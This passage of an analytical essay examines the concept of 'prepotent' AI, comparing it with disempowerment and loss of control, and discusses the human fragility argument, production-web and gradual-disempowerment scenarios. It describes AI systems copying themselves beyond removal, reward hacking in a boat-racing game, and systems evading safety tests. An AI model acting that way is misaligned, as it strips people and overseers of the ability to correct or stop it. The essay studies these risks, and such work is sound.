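Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He counts a drastic loss of humanity's long-term prospects as an "existential catastrophe", even if everyone survives.

As Carlsmith notes, disempowerment on this scale would be transformative in Karnofsky's sense. But it doesn't require prepotence. Suppose an AI system has hidden so many copies of itself that people could get rid of it only by destroying every computer in the world. They could do this and survive, but they don't agree to, and meanwhile the system takes over everything that matters. If they never agree, nearly everyone has permanently lost power. Yet on the strict reading of "cannot stop", the system isn't prepotent as long as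 a united humanity could still destroy the computers.

A prepotent system could also leave people with plenty of power. For example, machines that nobody can stop might spread across every desert, planting forests and changing the climate and the coastlines, but do nothing else. People would still have their governments, armies and businesses, and some could grow rich by selling the timber. They would have lost control of one enormous change, but they could still pursue most of their goals.

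Consent matters to Carlsmith's concern about disempowerment but not to Critch and Krueger's definition of prepotence. Carlsmith worries about disempowerment that AI systems impose on people, and he thinks that sharing power with AI might eventually be the right choice if people made it deliberately and understood what they were doing. If everyone agreed to hand the Earth over to a system that could never be removed, Carlsmith might not object, but the system would still be prepotent, and a later generation that changed its mind could do nothing about it.

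His argument is also about agents that seek power. Other writers now use "gradual disempowerment" for a process in which people lose influence little by little, without any AI system having to seize it, so readers can't tell from the word "disempowerment" alone whether a power-seeking agent is involved.

### Loss of control in two policy documents

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, a scientific review written by independent experts for governments, uses "loss of control" for situations where one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The European Union's 2025 code of practice, a voluntary guide to help makers of general-purpose AI comply with EU law, addresses the risk that humans will lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

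The EU's wording sets a much lower bar for loss of control. A model that failed to respond to one shutdown command in twenty would no longer be under *reliable* control, even if unplugging it always worked. The international report's wording excludes this case because unplugging the model is an obvious way to regain control.

Neither document's definition of loss of control requires a large effect on the world. Suppose a program for trading shares copies itself onto thousands of computers and goes on trading, and nobody knows how to find all the copies. This is a loss of control under either definition, but the program falls far short of the impact condition for prepotence. It may not be unstoppable either, because "no clear way" to regain control describes what people know at the time, and somebody might work out a method later.

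The reverse case, prepotence without loss of control, is harder to find, because a prepotent system is usually pictured as one that has escaped everyone's control. Critch and Krueger describe the deployment of prepotent AI as a loss of control for humanity. A collection of systems that each have an owner with an off switch wouldn't be prepotent, because if every owner could stop their own system's effects, all the owners acting together could stop everything.

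An AI system could arguably be prepotent without anyone losing control of it, if switching it off doesn't stop what it has started. Suppose a company tells an AI system to design a fast-growing alga and release it into the sea. The alga spreads through all the oceans, changes the atmosphere and proves impossible to remove. The AI did exactly what the company wanted, and the company can still direct it, modify it or shut it down. Nobody has lost control of an AI system under either definition, but its deployment has caused an unstoppable transformation. Whether the system counts as prepotent depends on how many of the alga's effects one attributes to the AI, and Critch and Krueger left open what counts as "bringing about" an outcome.

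### What became of the word "prepotent"

Few people seem to have adopted the term. The blog post on terminology welcomed it in 2020 and suggested that prepotence might be more useful than superintelligence for thinking about existential risk. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that covers 69 terms for advanced AI, lists "prepotent AI" with "rogue AI" and "runaway AI" under extremely hazardous capabilities. It puts "transformative AI" in a separate group, for terms about effects on society, although Critch and Krueger had deliberately defined prepotent AI as a kind of transformative AI. Being listed is weak evidence that people use a term, since the review aimed to be inclusive and notes that some of its terms are not widely recognised.

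Several works on closely related subjects use terms other than "prepotence". Carlsmith cites ARCHES for its account of how people might come to deploy a dangerous system, but builds his own argument around disempowerment. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates that argument and also ends with "permanent human disempowerment". The survey by Bales and colleagues doesn't cite ARCHES. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mainly discusses six terms: frontier AI, advanced AI, general-purpose AI, AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence.

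In policy, "loss of control" now does most of the work that "prepotent" might have done, and "disempowerment" has a similar role among researchers. Some of the reasons are probably practical. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reports that a good legal definition should be precise, understandable and practicable, and ideally let people tell before deployment whether a model meets it. A company can test whether its model obeys a shutdown command. To test for prepotence, it would have to estimate what all of humanity could do against everything the technology might lead to. (It can't have helped, in Brussels, that the word sounds like "arrogant" to Italians and Spaniards.)

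The terms used in place of "prepotence" are less exact. "Loss of control" can describe a fault that engineers quickly fix or a change that nobody can ever undo, so a writer who means the second has to add that it is irreversible and affects all of humanity. "Permanent disempowerment" conveys that the change is irreversible, but it may suggest an AI system that wants power, and it also covers cases in which people could have prevented the outcome by agreeing to act together.

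| Concept | What it measures | Whose control it concerns | Requires an agent? | Requires irreversibility? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepotence | The effects of deploying a technology, compared with what people could do about them | Humanity's control over the transformation | No | Yes; no group can stop or reverse the transformation |
| Superintelligence | Cognitive ability | Nobody's | Not by definition, but Bostrom's argument that it would be unstoppable assumes something like one | No |
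| Decisive strategic advantage | One actor's position relative to all others | The leading actor's potential control over the world | Yes, human or artificial | No; the actor may lose the advantage |
| Permanent disempowerment (Carlsmith) | How much power people have left | Nearly all humans' control over their future | Yes, in his argument | Yes, though disagreement among people may be what makes it permanent |
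| Loss of control (international report) | Whether AI systems operate outside human control | Anyone's control over the systems | No | Not strictly; there is no *clear* way to regain control |
| Loss of control (EU code) | Whether people can reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Human control over the model | No | No |

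## From unstoppable to unsurvivable: the human fragility argument

A technology that nobody can stop doesn't have to kill anyone. Critch and Krueger still suspect that most prepotent AI would be unsurvivable, meaning that it would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot live. They call their reasoning the human fragility argument. It has four premises:

1. Humans can live only within a narrow range of physical conditions.
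2. Machines can work in a much wider range.
3. A prepotent system changes the Earth on a global scale, and people can't stop or reverse the change.
4. Most large changes to the Earth, if they continue for long enough, push at least one condition outside the range that humans need.

Critch and Krueger conclude that if people deploy a prepotent system without any effort to keep it safe, it will probably make the Earth unsurvivable. They acknowledge that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others had already argued much the same.

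Critch and Krueger say that surviving prepotent AI is logically possible, and that its makers might, with great care, permanently keep its effects within limits people can live with. They put no number on the risk. CHAI, Critch's research centre, made a stronger claim in its announcement of ARCHES, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety”* (2020), which called the threat from prepotence "substantial (arguably inevitable)". Critch also went further when he told the Future of Life Institute that he thought almost all the prepotent AI we could conceivably make would be unsurvivable, although he added that he might be the one who was confused.

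### What humans need and machines don't

People need oxygen, liquid water, food containing complex substances they can digest, and air and drink free of many poisons. They can survive only within limited ranges of temperature, pressure and radiation. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch said that humans would die if you increased the amount of almost any chemical element on Earth. Machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where people would need machines to keep them alive.

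The first premise is clearly true of human bodies, but less clearly of the species. Clothes and heating let humans live in the Arctic, and a few thousand people in sealed shelters might outlast a ruined atmosphere. Critch mentioned a space colony as a possible way to survive. But shelters need power and spare parts, and an unstoppable industry might use up the same materials or dig up the ground the shelters stand on.

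A Mars rover isn't enough to support the second premise, because people built it in comfortable buildings on Earth. A system that maintains itself would need mines, power stations and chip factories, and chip factories need extremely pure water and steady temperatures. The premise is probably still true, because a factory can control its indoor climate and doesn't need breathable air outside.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses an argument by Blake Richards and others that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, computer chips and data centres. It would therefore want to preserve humanity, just as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. Richards and his colleagues argued that it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which they considered a long way off. Swoboda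 and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would probably find ways to get resources without human help, for example by making money on financial markets or manipulating public opinion.

That reply works only for a superintelligence, and a prepotent system may be much less intelligent than that. A simpler reply is that if a system needs human workers and can't force them to work, they could stop it by all agreeing to stay at home. A system that people could stop in this way would not be prepotent. Machines' dependence on people is therefore a good reason to think that prepotent AI is hard to build, but it is no reason to worry less about AI that is already prepotent.

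### How changes add up

The third premise follows from the definition of prepotent AI. But the argument is only about physical changes, so it gives no reason to expect Critch's AI politician to kill anyone if it leaves the air and water as they are.

The fourth premise is more difficult. Critch and Krueger accept that any particular way of making the Earth unsurvivable is unlikely, but they think there are so many ways that one of them could well happen. As an invented example, if human life depends on ten conditions and a system has an independent 10% chance of violating each, the chance that all ten hold is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one fails is about 65%.

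This calculation assumes that the ten risks are independent, and they may not be. If a single safeguard protects all ten conditions and has a 10% chance of failing, then either all ten are safe or none are, and the chance of disaster is only 10%. The number of ways to die matters much less if the makers of a system have found one precaution that deals with all of them.

Time matters too, because Critch and Krueger expect many changes to become deadly only if they compound. Heat is a good example. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, or 6,000 times as much. Suppose an automated industry starts out using as much power as humanity does now, gets it all from nuclear reactors, and grows by 30% a year. Nearly all this energy ends up as heat. At first the extra heat hardly matters, but it equals the heat from the Sun after

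ln 6,000 / ln 1.3 ≈ 33 years.

If a planet has to radiate twice as much heat, its absolute temperature rises by about 19%. For the Earth, that is a rise of roughly 50°C. If the industry grew by only 3% a year, this would take about three centuries. Nobody would have intended to heat the planet, and the machines might tolerate the heat well.

But a change that people can't stop may still end on its own. The industry might run out of fuel or move into space before the oceans got too hot. Machines that plant forests in deserts might stop once they had planted every desert. The fourth premise is convincing for systems that keep growing, but much less convincing for systems that make one enormous change and then stop.

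### Is a prepotent system like a random planet?

Critch and Krueger compare an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent AI to an arbitrarily generated planet. Most planets would kill a human visitor almost immediately, so most prepotent systems would presumably leave the Earth in a state that kills humans. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch said one would have to steer a prepotent system through a "keyhole" of futures in which the Earth stays habitable.

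The comparison is the weakest part of the argument, because nobody generates AI systems arbitrarily. Bricklayers build houses all the time, even though most ways of piling up ten thousand bricks don't produce one. Counting the alternatives to an outcome isn't enough to tell how likely it is, since people may be aiming for it.

Bales and colleagues describe AI researcher Ben Goertzel's similar objection to arguments about the goals of AI systems. Those arguments often start from what would be true of almost any goal. Goertzel points out that the goals of real systems will probably not be arbitrary, because human intentions, technical limits and training will constrain them. Bales and colleagues find the same fault on the other side of the debate, in the work of Gallow, who criticizes the claim that AI systems would tend to seek power. Gallow gets some of his results by assuming that a system's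 desires are a random sample of all possible desires. Bales and colleagues recommend that both sides pay more attention to the goals future systems are likely to have, and that anyone with strong reasons to think these goals will be essentially arbitrary state those reasons more clearly.

The planet comparison also leaves out where the change begins. A random planet could have any atmosphere, but a prepotent system would start with an Earth on which billions of people are alive. Humanity is the one case we know of in which something transformed the Earth as much as the definition requires, and there are now more people than ever. This is only limited reassurance about AI, because people live in the world they change, so they notice when the air becomes hard to breathe and have every reason to fix it.

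Other animals are in a position similar to the one humans would be in with prepotent AI. They couldn't stop the spread of farms and factories, and for most of that time hardly anyone tried to protect them. Many species died out, but many survived, so an unstoppable transformation isn't always fatal to those who can't stop it. However, animals have been partly protected by accident, because humans also need air and water, and protecting our own supply often protects theirs. Machines that don't need air or water would not have this reason to protect our supply.

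#### Design and side effects

Engineers designed the steam engine and its successors carefully, but these machines still warmed the climate as a side effect. A company that builds automated steelworks would test the quality and price of its steel, but might never test how ten million steelworks would affect the sea. People shape the features of a technology that they pay attention to. The other features can be close to arbitrary with respect to human survival, even though none of them is random.

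Machine learning offers small examples. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was supposed to win a boat-racing video game. Its designers rewarded it for scoring points, and it learned to steer in circles and collect points without winning. In another experiment, a system learned to pick up virtual apples and avoid monsters. It also learned to collect shields, which helped against the monsters, and it kept collecting them where there were no monsters. The designers of the boat-racing system rewarded the wrong thing, while the second system's training taught it a habit that was useful only in the situations it had met so far.

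A common objection is that developers control what they build and don't want to cause a catastrophe, which would be bad for business. Bales and colleagues find this reasonable in principle, but reply that developers may be unable to foresee a system's bad behaviour before they deploy it, in which case good intentions are not enough. The examples support this reply, but they are weak evidence about extinction. When a boat in a video game goes round in circles, someone can fix the reward and try again, but the same mistake in a prepotent system would be permanent.

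Human design therefore affects the odds of survival but doesn't guarantee it. The human fragility argument is also less informative than it appears, because its conclusion is about systems that nobody has made any effort to keep safe, and most developers will make some.

### How much effort would be enough?

Critch and Krueger treat this as a question about probability. If people deploy a prepotent system, one can think of it as a draw from a distribution of possible systems, and the shape of the distribution depends on how much coordinated effort humanity puts into safety. Let e be the amount and quality of this effort. What matters is then

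P(unsurvivable | prepotent, e).

Critch and Krueger expect this probability to fall as e rises, but they don't say how quickly, because working that out would require a rigorous theory of global human safety, which nobody has. If ordinary professional care brings the probability close to zero, the argument is not very alarming. If the probability stays near 90% until nearly everyone in AI research is working on human survival, the argument is a strong reason never to deploy a prepotent system.

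There are reasons for both optimism and pessimism about how much effort people will make and how much it will help. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* argues that building AI as a program that uses a language model to make plans and act on them could lower the risk of catastrophe in many ways, though how much will depend on what developers choose to build. By contrast, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and a start-up called Timaeus were founding a non-profit, Sequent, because they believed that "alignment is not on track". They want techniques that would give people more confidence in the safety of superintelligent systems. Their view is worth taking seriously because they work on the problem, but it concerns the present state of the research, not how much effort would be enough.

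Safety efforts also have to cover the system that becomes prepotent. Critch and Krueger think that if one group's AI becomes prepotent by learning from another group's algorithm, it is relatively likely to be unsurvivable, because nobody has made a coordinated effort to keep the combination safe.

#### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Two bodies of research on dangerous technology lead to different expectations. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard their operators try to prevent them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect each other in ways nobody planned for, and tightly coupled, so trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Critch and Krueger say that if AI turned the whole world into such a system, Perrow's theory would lead us to expect catastrophic failures by default.

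The stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they mention in a related discussion, fits Perrow's description quite well. Competing firms were using automated trading systems whose interactions contributed to the crash. Most prices recovered the same day. If the systems had been changing the atmosphere, recovery would have been much harder.

Research on high-reliability organisations is more encouraging. It suggests that extremely well-managed hazardous operations, such as air traffic control, can go for decades without an incident. Critch and Krueger ask whether a prepotent system could ever be as safe as such an organisation, and stay that safe indefinitely.

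Decades are a short time by this standard. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year would have a 97% chance of getting through 30 years safely, but only about a 50% chance of getting through 700 years and less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000. A safe 30-year record also doesn't prove that the risk is low. Even at a risk of 9.5% a year, one system in twenty would last 30 years without a catastrophe.

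But the annual risk might not stay constant. If it started at 1 in 1,000 and halved every ten years as the system improved, the total risk over all future time would be less than 2%. Long-term safety is therefore possible in principle without perfect safety at the start, but only if the system becomes safer quickly enough.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that reliable organisations can stop what they are doing. An air traffic controller can keep planes on the ground when a radar fails, while engineers find out what went wrong. People couldn't stop a prepotent system while they investigated a failure. Any equivalent of grounding the planes would have to be built in from the beginning and work without human help.

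The Montreal Protocol, which Critch and Krueger cite as a success of human coordination, shows how valuable it is to be able to stop. Scientists discovered in 1973 that industrial chemicals called CFCs damage the ozone layer, but countries took until 1987 to agree to ban them. People had spent decades harming one of the conditions for life on Earth without knowing it, yet there was still time to act because factories could stop making CFCs. Critch made a similar point about climate change in the Future of Life Institute interview. He didn't think humans could set all the Earth's "knobs" perfectly, but said that while we control them we can gradually correct our mistakes.

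### Could prepotent AI be good for people?

Critch concluded from human fragility that nobody should ever make prepotent AI. Many people he knew disagreed, and thought it would be best to build an extremely powerful machine that controls the Earth and protects humans, since we might otherwise destroy ourselves. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that this reasoning made sense but was very dangerous to act on, because if we try to build such a machine and get it wrong, we "definitely, definitely die".

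This is too strong, since a near miss might leave everyone alive under a guardian that forbids them to travel. But he is right that people couldn't correct even a near miss. Someone who cares only about survival should build the guardian only if humanity is more likely to survive with it than without it. If you think humanity has a 20% chance of destroying itself without a guardian, you would need to be more than 80% sure that it would survive with one. Even then, there is a reason to wait, since people can't undo building a guardian but can still build one later, when they know more, provided they are still alive.

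Critch and Krueger ask why anyone would take such a risk when they could build highly beneficial AI that isn't prepotent. An AI system could cure diseases, run power stations and watch for asteroids, and still have an off switch. Most of what people want from AI doesn't seem to require giving up the ability to stop it.

The best argument for prepotence is that an off switch can itself be dangerous. If one person can shut down the system that prevents pandemics, a terrorist could disable it by coercing that person. Anyone who can command a powerful system can also use it as a weapon. An incorruptible system that ignores everyone's orders would be safe from both kinds of misuse.

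But people could get most of this protection without prepotence. They could build a system that shuts down only if, say, two-thirds of the world's governments tell it to. A terrorist or a dictator could not stop or command it alone, but humanity could still stop it by acting together. The threshold shouldn't be too high, because requiring more governments to agree makes the system harder to shut down when something is wrong. Critch also liked having many off switches because, he said, if half of humanity were destroyed, the other half would quite likely notice and do something about it, which makes the species hard to wipe out as long as people can still act.

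Some people might object even to a guardian that worked perfectly. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch said that some people would be frightened simply because they couldn't stop it, and that others would object on principle even if they felt no fear. He thought we might conclude, after enough reflection on human autonomy, that an unstoppable system is fundamentally wrong. Someone who cares mainly about health, safety and freedom in daily life might reasonably disagree. The human fragility argument can't settle this, because it is only about whether people survive.

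Others hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would become good by itself. Bales and colleagues discuss Müller and Cannon's argument that a generally intelligent system would reflect on its goals and look for ethical coherence, so it might not keep a harmful goal. They reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination, so it isn't clear why AI would be different. The argument also doesn't apply to prepotent machines that are too simple to reflect.

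#### Is prepotence unavoidable?

The world could ban prepotent AI without creating a prepotent enforcer, because the definition includes a unanimity clause. Human governments enforcing a ban could lift it if everyone agreed, so the ban would not be unstoppable in the relevant sense. Without that clause, one could object that the choice is an illusion, since making sure that nobody ever builds prepotent AI would take an authority that no country could resist, and this authority would itself be prepotent. The world would need an unstoppable enforcer only if it wanted the ban to last even after all of humanity had changed its mind.

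The computer scientist Virginia Dignum rejects the idea that AI is inevitable. In a podcast interview for the Carnegie Council, she argued that technology reflects deliberate human decisions about what to build and who benefits. Swoboda and colleagues quote similar advice from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said "don't build one" about an all-powerful, tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer".

Pinker's advice not to build the Doomsday Computer is good, but it only helps people who know they are building one. Swoboda and colleagues point out, in reply to a different argument, that separate groups of researchers could each do something reasonable and together create a serious danger if someone combined their results without enough thought. In that case, nobody may ever decide to build the Doomsday Computer.

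## How transformative AI could become prepotent without anyone intending it

A company that knew its product would kill everyone would presumably not release it. Critch and Krueger therefore ask what mistakes could lead people to deploy unsurvivable AI anyway. They sort the possibilities with a series of questions about the developers, and the first "yes" decides the type:

1. *Uncoordinated development.* Was no single team mainly responsible? For example, hundreds of companies might automate their factories, and only the factories taken together would be impossible to stop.
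2. *Unrecognised prepotence.* Did the team fail to see that people would be unable to stop the technology? It might test one copy of a purchasing program, find it harmless, and sell ten million copies that together take control of the world's raw materials.
3. *Unrecognised misalignment.* Did the team know that the technology was prepotent, but wrongly believe that humanity would survive it? It might build a permanent guardian of the climate that keeps the temperature right but lets the oxygen run low.
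4. *Involuntary deployment.* Did the technology come into use against the team's wishes? Hackers might steal a system that the team had locked away because it was dangerous.
5. *Voluntary deployment.* If every answer is no, the developers knowingly allowed it. A terrorist group might build such a system in the hope of threatening its enemies.

This scheme covers every case, since the fifth type includes any that the questions don't assign to another type. But a disaster can have several causes, and the order of the questions hides some of them. If a team doesn't realise that its system is prepotent and hackers then steal it, the case counts as unrecognised prepotence, although better security would also have prevented the disaster.

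Hardly any of these developers want everyone to die. Critch and Krueger compare an accidental release to a nuclear power plant meltdown, which someone is responsible for but nobody intends. Even in the voluntary cases, the terrorists expect to stay in control, and other people may mean well but be following a confused moral argument, perhaps one from an AI system. Only developers who don't care about human survival would accept extinction as a side effect.

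### How a mistake about reach becomes a mistake about safety

Critch and Krueger think that AI is relatively likely to be unsurvivable if its makers haven't recognised that it is prepotent, because they will have planned their safety work around an underestimate of its reach. Suppose a company makes software to run warehouses. It tests only for accidents inside a warehouse and releases the software with ten serious faults, expecting to find and correct them within a year. Those decisions are reasonable for ordinary warehouse software, but if this software can spread beyond anyone's control, the tests were too narrow and the faults may be permanent.

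A small trial can be misleading even if the developers run it well. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of AI risks to society, describes an imagined chatbot that advises people about stress. In a six-month trial, users say it helps and almost never regret using it. It then becomes so popular that more than half of people aged 20 to 30 use it regularly. The trial had not included whole groups of friends, and friends who all get the same advice take it more seriously. When the chatbot tells them to get some distance from whatever is causing them stress, many leave their jobs or colleges together, and unemployment rises. This chatbot is nowhere near prepotent, but its makers could not have learned its effect on groups from a trial on individuals.

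Testing can also select for systems whose dangerous abilities the tests miss. Suppose developers have 1,000 candidate systems, of which 100 are prepotent, and ten of those 100 show no dangerous ability in tests. The developers discard the other 90, leaving 910 systems, of which ten are prepotent. The proportion has fallen from one in ten to one in 91, but running the same tests again won't catch the remaining ten. Critch and Krueger point out that this can happen without any system intending to deceive anyone. A system that can plan might also learn to get around the tests to reach its goal.

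### Races, weakness and bad discussions

Critch and Krueger describe four conditions in society that make these mistakes more likely, and they don't claim that the list is complete.

If two teams are racing to build powerful AI, each has a reason to take time and money away from safety, even if both understand the danger. This makes them more likely to overlook what their systems can do. They may also guard those systems badly, since good security is hard to set up in a hurry. A military group that was losing the race might deploy its system in desperation.

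People who leave nearly all work to machines could also lose the abilities they need to manage dangerous technology. To detect this, Critch and Krueger would track measures such as attention span, literacy, numeracy, working memory and social skills. They note that much of the research on how media and the internet affect health is observational, not experimental, so it is hard to base clear policies on it.

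A society that can't discuss the danger sensibly is also less likely to avoid it. People might stop listening after too many false alarms, or the subject might divide them along party lines, as climate change has. Researchers might keep quiet because the details of a danger could help someone cause it, or because their warnings would sound like science fiction. Louder warnings would counter this silence but might lead to more false alarms, so no single remedy would solve all these problems.

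Critch gave the Future of Life Institute his very rough impression of how AI researchers reacted to the subject in 2020. Some asked how anyone could worry about extinction when robots couldn't fold laundry. Others said things were moving so fast that anything might happen, and some thought machines would obviously replace us and we could do nothing to stop it. He guessed that fewer than one in ten wanted to do something about the problem.

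Economic displacement, the remaining condition, could make AI prepotent by itself.

### The machine economy

Critch told the Future of Life Institute that the most likely cause of extinction from AI was side effects among many AI systems and the people competing to use them. A company has good commercial reasons to make its AI do what its customers want, but much less reason to prevent harm that arises only from everyone's AI combined, because no customer is paying it to do so.

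Critch and Krueger also doubt that powerful AI would stay with one owner for long. Its makers would want to sell copies, rivals would imitate it, and outsiders would demand a share of control. To show why this could be dangerous, they imagine that half of humanity becomes able to think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance greatly, but if the industries that sped up most were the polluting ones, they could quickly ruin the environment even though nobody wanted them to.

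The machine economy scenario develops in a similar way, through changes that each seem sensible. Idealistic people set up autonomous corporations, companies that run without human managers, to make finance or supply chains more efficient and transparent. Similar companies take over manufacturing, and later mining, oil drilling and forestry. If some combination of them can sustain and expand itself without people, humanity no longer has anything to bargain with.

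People start with a lot of economic bargaining power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and that about 60% of GDP pays for labour. The following timeline, with invented dates, shows how people might lose this power.

| Year | What the automated firms do | What people could still withhold | Category |
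|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Trade shares and manage deliveries | Most work, most spending and all raw materials | Neither |
| 2040 | Most manufacturing and office work | Raw materials, electricity and many repairs | Transformative |
| 2047 | Mining, forestry and power generation as well | A few essential repairs | Transformative |
| 2050 | All repairs, and the defence of their own sites | Nothing that the firms need | Prepotent |

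The firms become transformative around 2040, when they do most of the work people used to be paid for and the change is as large as the industrial revolution. People could still shut them down by refusing to sell them ore and electricity.

By 2047 machines might do 99.9% of the work, but a small group of people could still stop everything. Suppose 5,000 technicians repair the transformers in the electrical grid, and no machine can do it. If they all stayed at home, the transformers would fail one after another, and firms would stop for lack of electricity. The share of work that people do is therefore a poor measure of how much power they have. The technicians would probably be very well paid, so firms would have a strong reason to automate their jobs next. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

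Critch and Krueger say only that the machine economy *could* be prepotent once people have nothing left to withhold from it. (They credit this argument to Turing, although the passage they quote from him is about machines that outthink us, not about companies.) They are right to be cautious, because people might still be able to stop it by force, just as a country may be able to invade a neighbour it doesn't trade with. They might blow up the mines or cut the power lines, for example. The machine economy becomes prepotent only when force would fail too, for instance because the firms guard their sites, rebuild faster than people can destroy, and make the weapons and fuel any army would need. This is why the firms in the timeline defend their own sites by 2050.

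Even then, no individual firm has to be prepotent, so inspecting the firms one at a time might not find any that are. Humanity could probably overpower any one of them, but that firm's competitors would take over its customers and the economy would carry on.

Critch and Krueger class this as uncoordinated development. Nobody is in charge of the whole machine economy, so nobody has designed it to keep people alive. Its waste or use of resources would therefore probably become deadly, according to the human fragility argument. To avoid this, the leading firms would have to provide something like welfare payments and environmental protection to people who could offer them nothing in return.

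### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch described the machine economy in a set of short stories. "Multipolar" means having many powerful actors instead of one.

In the first story, software companies sell an assistant that helps managers make profitable decisions. Managers find it can do nearly their whole job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other because they can make deals faster. Together with factories that can build almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages, and everyone can buy cheap goods. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them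 happy. By the time people are sure something is wrong, the factories are everywhere, well defended and necessary for daily life. The web gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks and regulators try hard to keep up, but countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. The ending is always the same. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front.

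It may be easier to persuade a whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group. Similarly, making one company's AI safer might achieve little if a less careful competitor then takes its business. Critch thinks it is worth making individual systems care about human survival, but he also wants to reduce competitive pressure and give companies better ways to cooperate.

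The stories are weak evidence that the result is robust, since they all end the same way only because Critch wrote them that way. How plausible they are depends on how strong competition is compared with everything that might resist it. Critch warns that AI companies might lower their safety standards to keep up with each other, but he also cites policy researchers who point out that races to the top have happened before and that competition probably works differently in different industries. He adds that some robust processes are good for people, such as the routines that keep high-reliability organisations safe.

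The argument doesn't depend on speed, but one version of the story is very fast. Automated organisations earn a digital currency by arranging deals between companies, and within six months they are making agreements to build mines and factories. In the second year they cover the Earth with factories that each build five more a day. If none ran out of materials, one factory would become 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, in ten days. People might have had several years to stop the slow production web, but here they would have only months, and they would be enjoying free houses for most of that time.

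#### The same story in 2023

Critch and Russell retell the production web in their taxonomy and add several comparisons to make the idea that an industry could threaten humanity seem less strange. An algal bloom grows without any human involvement and can poison swimmers as a side effect. People built the fossil fuel industry but now find it very difficult to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulation. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else, so they have to protect the trees to eat.

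The ant comparison is the closest to prepotence because the ants have lost an ability. The fossil fuel industry shows how a harmful industry can protect itself, but people could still close it if they agreed to.

The 2023 story is less clear than the 2021 one about whether people could still stop the automated companies. Critch and Russell write that people are "unable to stop them from operating", but in their best ending people organise a shutdown, followed by decades of hardship and possibly famine. If that ending is possible, the production web was not yet prepotent on the strict reading, because people could still stop it, though with terrible consequences. Their worst endings are a war with the companies, or extinction before people mount any common defence.

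Their taxonomy has six types of risk, and it roughly follows the five types from 2020:

| Critch and Krueger | Critch and Russell |
|---|---|
| Uncoordinated development | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Unrecognised prepotence | Effects bigger than expected |
| Unrecognised misalignment | Effects worse than expected |
| Involuntary deployment | No separate type, but a leak can count as "bigger than expected" |
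| Voluntary deployment | Wilful indifference, use as a weapon by criminals, use as a weapon by states |

The types in the 2020 taxonomy all end in human extinction, while those in the 2023 taxonomy cover any harm to a whole society, such as unfair hiring or a breakdown of trust. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the 2023 taxonomy doesn't explicitly consider extinction. The wider scope makes the 2023 version useful to regulators who don't believe AI could cause extinction, but the taxonomy no longer separates harms that people can correct from harms that they can't. That distinction still matters to Critch and Russell, who want institutions to check whether humanity remains able to shut down or redirect the world's algorithms as a whole.

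### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Krueger and four others, extends the idea of the machine economy to politics and culture. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they can't run without people. People can influence these systems on purpose, for example by voting or by boycotting a company, but the systems' need for their work may matter more. A government that needs educated workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that depends on taxes has to keep taxpayers reasonably content. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse his orders. If AI did the work, produced the tax revenue and replaced the soldiers, all these reasons would disappear.

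Kulveit and colleagues find a partial precedent in rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can therefore afford to pay less attention to their citizens. The precedent is suggestive, but oil doesn't settle the matter. Norway has a great deal of it and is a democracy. (It was also a democracy before it found the oil, so it may be important to have good institutions before the money arrives.)

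Using one system to repair another can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose automation leaves most people without wages, so governments tax the automated firms and pay everyone an income. People are no longer poor, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

People as a whole may lose their influence even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may live well, perhaps better than ever, but decide less and less. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to get what they need, for example because machines outbid them for land and energy.

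Relative disempowerment may never become prepotence. If people still have enough physical control over power stations and computers, they can reverse their disempowerment whenever they all agree to. But by then AI might be writing most of what people read and choosing which news reaches them, which could make agreement very hard. The definition of prepotence assumes that everyone agrees, so AI that only made agreement harder would not count as prepotent, at least until people also lost the physical ability to act.

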